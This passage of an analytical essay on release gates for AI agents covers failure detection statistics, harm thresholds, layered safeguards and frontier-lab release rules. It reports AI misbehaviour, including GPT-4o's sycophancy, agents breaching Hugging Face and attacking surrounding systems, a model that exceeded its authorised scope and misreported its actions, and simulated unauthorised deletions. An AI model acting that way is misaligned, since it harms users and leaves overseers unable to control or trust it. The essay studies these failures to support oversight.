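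In its account of July 20, 2026, OpenAI doesn't say how long access was paused. It reports seeing no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access. That is encouraging, but an upper bound on the failure rate can't be calculated without the number and length of the runs.

### Causes, and which of them more runs would cure

The next table assigns a main cause to each failure. This takes some judgement, because several failures had more than one cause.

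| Failure | Time in use | Main cause of the miss | Would more runs of the same tests have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's sycophancy | Up to 5 days | No measure for the failure | No |
| Anthropic's serving faults | Up to about a month | Noise hid a real fall | Yes, if run on the live service |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning effort | 34 days | Anthropic saw a fall and accepted it | No |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 15 days | Tested build unlike the released one, and too few tests of resumed sessions | No |
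| Claude Code's instruction to write less | 4 days | Tests too narrow | Probably not |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Not stated | Runs longer than those tested | Only partly |

The obvious way to reduce noise is to run the test more times. Suppose the 3% drop in Claude Code was three percentage points, and scores varied between passes as much as Bjarnason and colleagues found, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. A single pass of each version could easily miss the drop, but about four passes of each would have an 80% chance of detecting it. Pairing the results task by task, as Kübler and colleagues do, could reduce the number of passes needed. But more passes help only if the test includes the kinds of task that were affected. Anthropic found the drop after broadening its tests, so repeating the original ones might only have shown more precisely that their scores had not changed.

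Serving faults can take far more runs to detect, because they affect only some requests. Suppose a fault affects 1% of the support agent's runs and lowers their success rate from 90% to 60%. The overall rate falls by 0.3 points, which would take about 160,000 runs before the fault and as many after it to detect. If the fault is confined to one group of servers out of 100, testing each group separately would take far fewer runs. About 70 per group, or 7,000 in all, would give an 80% chance of detecting the faulty group, even after a correction for making 100 comparisons. The team would need to know which servers handled each run, which an outside supplier may not reveal.

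A small number of runs can be enough to detect a failure that a gate has missed, once someone creates a measure for it. If an expert suspects that a candidate flatters people, the team can write prompts that invite flattery and grade the replies of the candidate and the current version. Detecting a rise in sycophantic replies from 5% to 15% would take about 140 runs of each version. The vague unease of OpenAI's testers was therefore valuable, because the company could have used it to decide what to measure.

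Claude Code's memory fault appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so shorter tests could not have caught it, however often they were repeated. One test that resumed an idle session and checked whether the earlier reasoning was still there would probably have caught it, if run on the right build. An internal-only experiment made the fault harder to reproduce, and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions, even when staff tested external builds.

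OpenAI had faced a similar question six months earlier, when users complained about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the company moved all its staff to the same setup as customers and removed more than 60 switches for experimental features. Williams and colleagues suspected that a similar difference between the test and live systems caused their worst replay forecast.

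The Codex investigation also shows that a wave of complaints is not always proof of a bad update. After a week of full-time work, the team had found several small faults but no single large one. The faults included slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Changes in how people used the agent may also have contributed. A growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the agent summarises a conversation that has nearly filled its available space and continues from the summary. OpenAI's tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose.

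Short runs can reveal the failures of long ones only if those failures can also occur early in a run. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an unauthorised action, a run of 20 steps has a 0.2% chance of containing one and a run of 2,000 steps has an 18% chance. In that case, a hundred short runs provide about as much evidence as one long run. But if the risk starts only after the agent has compacted its instructions twice, short runs provide no evidence about it. The team has to test some runs as long as the longest it intends to allow, or limit runs in use to the lengths it has tested.

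The change to reasoning effort differs from the others because the tests did detect the loss, but Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind. More runs would have measured the loss more accurately, but they could not have shown what customers preferred. Anthropic might have learned that by first giving the new default to a random share of them.

### Why these cases give no overall miss rate

These cases can't show how often gates fail, because the companies chose to publish them, mostly after too many complaints to ignore. A fault that few people noticed would probably never have led to a public account. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a classification of measurement failures, puts the time to detect silent changes in a model's behaviour at between a day and several weeks, though some changes may never be detected.

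The number of successful updates is usually missing as well. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had released five major updates to GPT-4o. If the sycophantic one was among them, one failure in five gives a 95% interval of 0.5% to 72% for the failure rate, and even that range is unreliable because the example was chosen because it failed. Lists of failed updates also leave out the times a gate worked. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

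*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) uses Microsoft's internal incident records, a broader source than published stories. People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. The AI incidents also took about 70% longer to mitigate. The detection figures suggest that reliance on human reports is common, though many of the incidents were failed deployments and other faults that have little to do with a release gate.

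Checking every release, including those that seemed fine, would give a fairer picture. *TactiNavi* (2026) applied release checks to all 15 revisions of an AI game coach after they had gone live, and only one passed. One that failed had improved correctness by 25.0 points on the situations it was meant to fix but lowered it by 20.8 points elsewhere. Testing only the targeted situations would have missed that drop. The other 13 may not have been harmful, because a revision could fail simply for lacking evidence of an improvement. Results from one small product are also weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

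*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) explains that an organisation that ships some updates on test results alone, and runs live comparisons only for doubtful ones, stops learning whether its confident decisions were right. The remedy is to pick a random share of the updates it would have shipped on test results alone and compare them with the previous version in real use. A team that gives every update a canary release already has such comparisons, though they can miss rare failures. Measuring how often updates pass the tests but fail in use would still be slow. If a team followed up 5 random releases and found no such failures, the true rate could be as high as 45%, and after 50 it could still be 6%.

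## Combining the evidence into a decision to ship, hold or restrict

The support agent's limit of one unauthorised deletion in 100,000 runs has so far been the owner's unexplained choice. An owner can derive such a limit from how much harm it is willing to accept.

### From tolerable harm to a threshold

Suppose an agent completes $N$ runs a day and attempts a harmful action in a share $a$ of them. Its safeguards miss a share $m$ of the attempts, and each completed action costs $c$ on average. The expected cost per day is

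$$C = N\,a\,m\,c$$

If a wrongly deleted record costs the support company £500 in staff time, compensation and lost custom, and the company will accept a loss of £1,000 a day, the highest tolerable rate of attempts is

$$a = \frac{C}{N\,m\,c} = \frac{1{,}000}{200{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 500} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

Here the agent attempts an unauthorised deletion once per 1,000 runs, and the permission check misses 1% of these attempts. The agent therefore completes one unauthorised deletion per 100,000 runs, which is the owner's limit. If traffic doubles and the owner still allows the same total number of deletions, the limit falls to one per 200,000 runs.

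The average cost is usually the least reliable number in this calculation. If 1 in 1,000 wrongful deletions destroys a business customer's account at a cost of £1 million, those cases add £1,000 to the average and triple it. A team that has seen only a few dozen wrongful deletions has probably never seen such a case.

Expected cost is also a poor guide to disasters. Suppose a fault could make the agent delete the whole customer database about once in a century, at a cost of £50 million. That averages about £1,400 a day, close to the £1,000 from single deletions. But the company can absorb single deletions indefinitely, while losing the database could put it out of business. The customers who would lose their data also gain little from the money the agent saves.

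With a fixed limit, the owner doesn't have to weigh such losses against savings, and people who want to ship will find the limit harder to argue away. But a version just inside the limit passes while one just outside fails, even if they differ very little, and the limit can block a candidate that is safer than the current version. The owner can reasonably set fixed limits for severe harms, then use expected cost to choose among the versions that meet them.

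No test could support a limit of one lost database per century, because that would take about 22 billion clean runs, or 300 years of traffic. The owner instead has to make it impossible for the agent to delete the database, for example with permissions that let a run delete only the record of the customer it is serving. Hsu and colleagues also want agent platforms to make forbidden actions unavailable in software, rather than only prohibit them by policy.

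### What safeguards add, and when they fail together

With one attempt in 1,000 runs and a check that misses 1% of attempts, the agent sits exactly at the owner's limit, so the team is unlikely ever to show that it is below it. Suppose a person must now approve each deletion and misses 5% of the wrong ones. If the reviewer's mistakes are unrelated to the check's, the rate falls to

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{20} = \frac{1}{2{,}000{,}000}$$

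They are probably related, however. The attempts that get past the check tend to be those that look authorised, and these will also tend to convince a person. The correct calculation uses the reviewer's error rate on those attempts alone:

$$P(\text{deletion}) = a \times P(\text{check misses}\mid\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses}\mid\text{check missed})$$

If the reviewer approves half of the attempts that the check misses, the rate is 1 in 200,000, ten times the rate given by simple multiplication.

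The team can test each layer on what the previous layer let through. The agent makes about 200 attempts a day, so ten days of logs would provide about 2,000 real attempts for testing the check.

| Layer | Test | Result | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 20,000 runs | 20 attempts | 1 in 630 runs |
| Permission check | 2,000 attempts | 20 missed | 1.6% |
| Reviewer | The 20 attempts the check missed | 2 approved | 34% |

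Each bound has 98.3% confidence, so all three hold together with at least 95% confidence. Multiplying them gives at most one completed deletion in about 117,000 runs, which meets the limit. Counting deletions alone would have required 300,000 runs without one. The result applies to the candidate only if its attempts resemble those in the logs, so the team should also put the candidate's own attempts through the check and the reviewer.

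Making deletions reversible adds another safeguard. If the database keeps deleted records for 30 days, as in the canary release, only about one wrongful deletion in 20 should become permanent. But if the accounts deleted by mistake are mostly dormant ones, whose loss customers are least likely to notice, far more than one in 20 will be permanent.

A single misjudgement can both increase the danger and remove the safeguard. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. If OpenAI had calculated the risk by multiplying its low estimate of the danger by its monitor's usual miss rate, both numbers would have been too low for the same reason.

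Reviewers can become less reliable as the agent's behaviour worsens. If an update makes bad proposals ten times as common, the same staff have more of them to catch and less time for each. Hsu and colleagues treat approval logs that show "reflexive acceptance" as evidence against a claim that people control the agent. They also warn that when many agents share a platform, one overly broad set of access rights exposes all of them at once.

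### A complete gate for the support agent

Suppose the team now has a candidate that should resolve more requests. Before testing it, the owner sets these limits.

| Severity | Failure | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Deleting many customers' records | Impossible in software |
| Severe | Unauthorised deletion | At most 1 completed in 100,000 runs; attempts rise by less than 10 per 10,000 runs |
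| Moderate | Wrong refund | Rise of less than 40 per 10,000 runs |
| Minor | Unresolved request | Rise of less than 150 per 10,000 runs |

Engineers first test the software limits and the rollback procedure. The team then draws 20,000 recent conversations at random and, for each one, restores the database to its state at the time. Both versions handle every request from the beginning, with a simulated customer. The team also tests long runs and sessions resumed after a break, and checks how often the candidate suspects it is being tested during the riskiest tasks.

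The 40,000 runs cost £4,000 at 10p each. The agent proposes a deletion in about 2% of them, so people can read all 800 proposals in about 27 hours, at two minutes each.

The team may extend the test once, to 60,000 runs per version, and splits the usual 2.5% error allowance between the two looks. If runs and measures are independent, a candidate exactly as good as the current version has about a 79% chance of passing all three margins at the first look and will almost always pass by the second. Suppose the results per 10,000 runs are as follows.

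| Measure | Current | Candidate | Upper limit of the rise | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unresolved requests | 1,000 | 920 | −14 | 150 | Pass |
| Wrong refunds | 100 | 107 | 30 | 40 | Pass |
| Attempted deletions, 20,000 runs | 10 | 14.5 | 12.3 | 10 | Inconclusive |
| Attempted deletions, 60,000 runs | 10 | 12.5 | 6.8 | 10 | Pass |

The first count of attempts was 29 against 20, which is compatible with no change and with more than a doubling. Under the written rule, that result is neither a pass nor a failure, and the team must run the extension. If the second look had also been inconclusive, the rule would have barred the candidate from deleting records. The team could still have released it with the deletion tool switched off, but would have needed to retest it in that form first, because customers' deletion requests may then count as unresolved.

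The candidate has passed the comparison but not yet the fixed limit. At 12.5 attempts per 10,000 runs and a 1% miss rate, about 1.25 deletions per 100,000 runs would get past the check. With a reviewer as good as the one tested earlier, the upper bound is about 1 completed deletion in 114,000 runs, even after allowing for the second look. The candidate can therefore go to customers only if a person approves each deletion.

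The team runs it for a week on copied traffic and then releases it to 1% of customers for seven days, 10% for seven and 50% for at least two. Reviewers would see about 40, 400 and 2,000 proposed deletions a day at these steps. Any of the following stops the rollout:

- one completed unauthorised deletion
- a sequential test showing that attempts are more common than with the current version
- a serious harm that fits none of the severity classes
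- a significant shortfall in logged runs

After a stop, the team withdraws the deletion and refund tools, rolls back the release and finds the cause. It brings the candidate back only after a fix and new tests.

The team can drop the approval step only if at most one unauthorised deletion gets past the check in 474,000 runs, a total the team would reach on the eighteenth day of the schedule. This candidate would have about a 2% chance of meeting that requirement. If engineers improved the check so that it missed 0.1% of attempts, the chance would be about 88%. Even then, the team should first remove approval for a small share of customers.

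Until the check improves, staff would spend about 133 hours a day approving 4,000 deletions at full release, which would cost about £3,300 at £25 an hour. The candidate resolves 1,600 more requests a day, which would save £6,400 if each saves £4 of staff time. It also makes 140 more wrong refunds, which cost £700 at £5 each. The net gain is about £2,400 a day, so the restricted release is worth making.

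### The cost of waiting

Holding a candidate keeps customers on the current version, which also fails. Suppose the current version wrongly deletes two records a day. The team is 90% confident that a candidate will reduce this to one every two days, but there is a 10% chance that it will raise it to 20 a day. Three more weeks of testing would forgo an expected saving of

$$0.9 \times 1.5 \times 21 \approx 28 \text{ records}$$

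Releasing the candidate at once, and withdrawing it within three days if it turns out to be worse, would cost an expected

$$0.1 \times 18 \times 3 \approx 5 \text{ records}$$

On these figures, the team should not wait. But if the bad outcome were 2,000 deletions a day, the expected loss from an immediate release would be 600 records. A test of 10,000 runs without a deletion would rule out a rate above about 60 deletions a day. With 60 as the worst case, the expected loss from releasing would be about 17 records. Short tests can therefore rule out the worst outcomes, and the team can look for smaller ones during a staged rollout, while some customers already benefit.

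This argument depends on the team's 90% confidence, which could easily be too high if it comes from the people who built the candidate. It is also much weaker for harms that nobody can reverse or quickly detect.

The opposite mistake is to compare the candidate's upper bound with the current version's average failure rate. This favours the current version simply because it has completed more runs. If the current version exceeds the fixed limit, the owner should restrict it while testing continues, because holding the candidate is then not a safe default.

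### Who decides

Before the test, the owner should date and store the limits, margins, extension and stop rules, and the name of the person who will decide. The team that built the candidate supplies evidence and can withdraw it, but should not make the final decision, because its members have deadlines to meet and months of work to defend.

Overriding a failed limit will sometimes be sensible, for example when a release fixes a security flaw or a test turns out to have measured the wrong thing. Anyone with a serious concern should be able to pause a release, but only someone outside the team that built the agent should be able to override a failed limit and ship. That person should record the rule, the evidence, the reason for the override and what they expect to happen, so that the organisation can later compare those expectations with what happened. The organisation should not let anyone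 override the limits on catastrophic harm.

The rules should also account for an expert's unease about a release, even when no test covers it. Some testers half-noticed the flattery in GPT-4o, but OpenAI had no test for it. The support company could let any expert reviewer delay a release for three working days, during which the reviewer and the team would try to turn the concern into a test. This may need only a few hundred runs. If they can't create a test, the approver would have to decide and explain the decision in writing. An unlimited veto would be too strong, since almost any new version will seem strange to someone.

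OpenAI divides these roles at company level. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal group of leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. In November 2026, OpenAI also announced assessments by four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. Such assessors can challenge the company's evidence, but this does not in itself let them stop a release.

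### What developers publish about their release rules

The Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that reaches "High" capability in one of these areas needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. At the "Critical" level, it needs them during development as well.

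OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets Californian and European law. The risks it covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that judgement out of date. OpenAI has treated a model as having reached a capability threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Similarly, the support agent's gate keeps the restriction in place when the evidence is inconclusive.

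However, the rule for accepting risk sets no maximum failure rate, required number of runs or confidence level. It relies on "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Leaving out these limits is understandable for a cyberattack or a weapon, where a failure rate per run would mean little. It is harder to justify for more common failures that OpenAI already counts, such as exceeding instructions or misreporting work.

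OpenAI's releases in the autumn of 2026 include an example of each decision. It restricted GPT-6 Astra, the first model it placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes limiting advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and adding monitors that can pause or stop a task. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to widen access once it was confident in the model's behaviour with that group. The company acknowledged that these safeguards can also interrupt legitimate work, including efforts to fix security flaws.

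The same post shows why sample sizes matter. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack surrounding systems 56% of the time and Astra never did, but the post doesn't include the number of tests. Astra's true rate under those conditions could be as high as 14% if there were 20 tests, but only 0.3% if there were 1,000. The improvement over Sol would be clear in either case, but the remaining risk would be very different.

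OpenAI held the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions. It had also become more persistent, and Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, describes how the company weighed this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. The two faults are particularly dangerous together, because it is harder to notice that a model has exceeded its authority when it misreports its actions.

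OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 is good evidence that alignment tests can stop a commercially important release at the company. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI set a rule in advance, because its statement that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" gives no numerical threshold. Without the scores, margins and numbers of runs, outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly missed a strict standard or fell well short of a looser one. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, approves of the outcome but argues that a private company should not be responsible for such a decision. About seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

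OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, the day after the GPT-6.2 system card, describes layers of protection for research, internal use and public release. Models in research work in isolated environments. During internal use, OpenAI tests their alignment and monitors them closely, and after public release it guards against misuse and misaligned behaviour. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) says that training is offline, that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order.

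An earlier rule covers unclear evidence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

These numerical limits on response times reduce the harm that follows a detected failure, but they give little information about how often failures happen or go unnoticed. The support agent handles about 80 runs in 35 seconds and about 4,200 in 30 minutes.

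OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring, deployment simulation and adversarial auditing as sources of evidence, but the list doesn't specify how much of each a release needs.

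Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic once promised to pause the training of models it could not adequately control, but withdrew that promise in a February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August, after OpenAI had paused some of its training, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Outsiders would need the safeguards' failure rates to check that claim.

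Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also bases its main thresholds on dangerous capabilities. Such thresholds determine when a model needs stronger protection, but they don't specify how often an agent may delete the wrong record or how many runs are needed to show that it stays within that limit. None of the release rules described here sets either number, though companies may have unpublished internal limits. Developers sometimes publish sample sizes with their results, as OpenAI did for the 54,218 coding tasks in its Astra comparison. If a company published the required sample size and margin before the test, outsiders could check whether it had followed its own rule.
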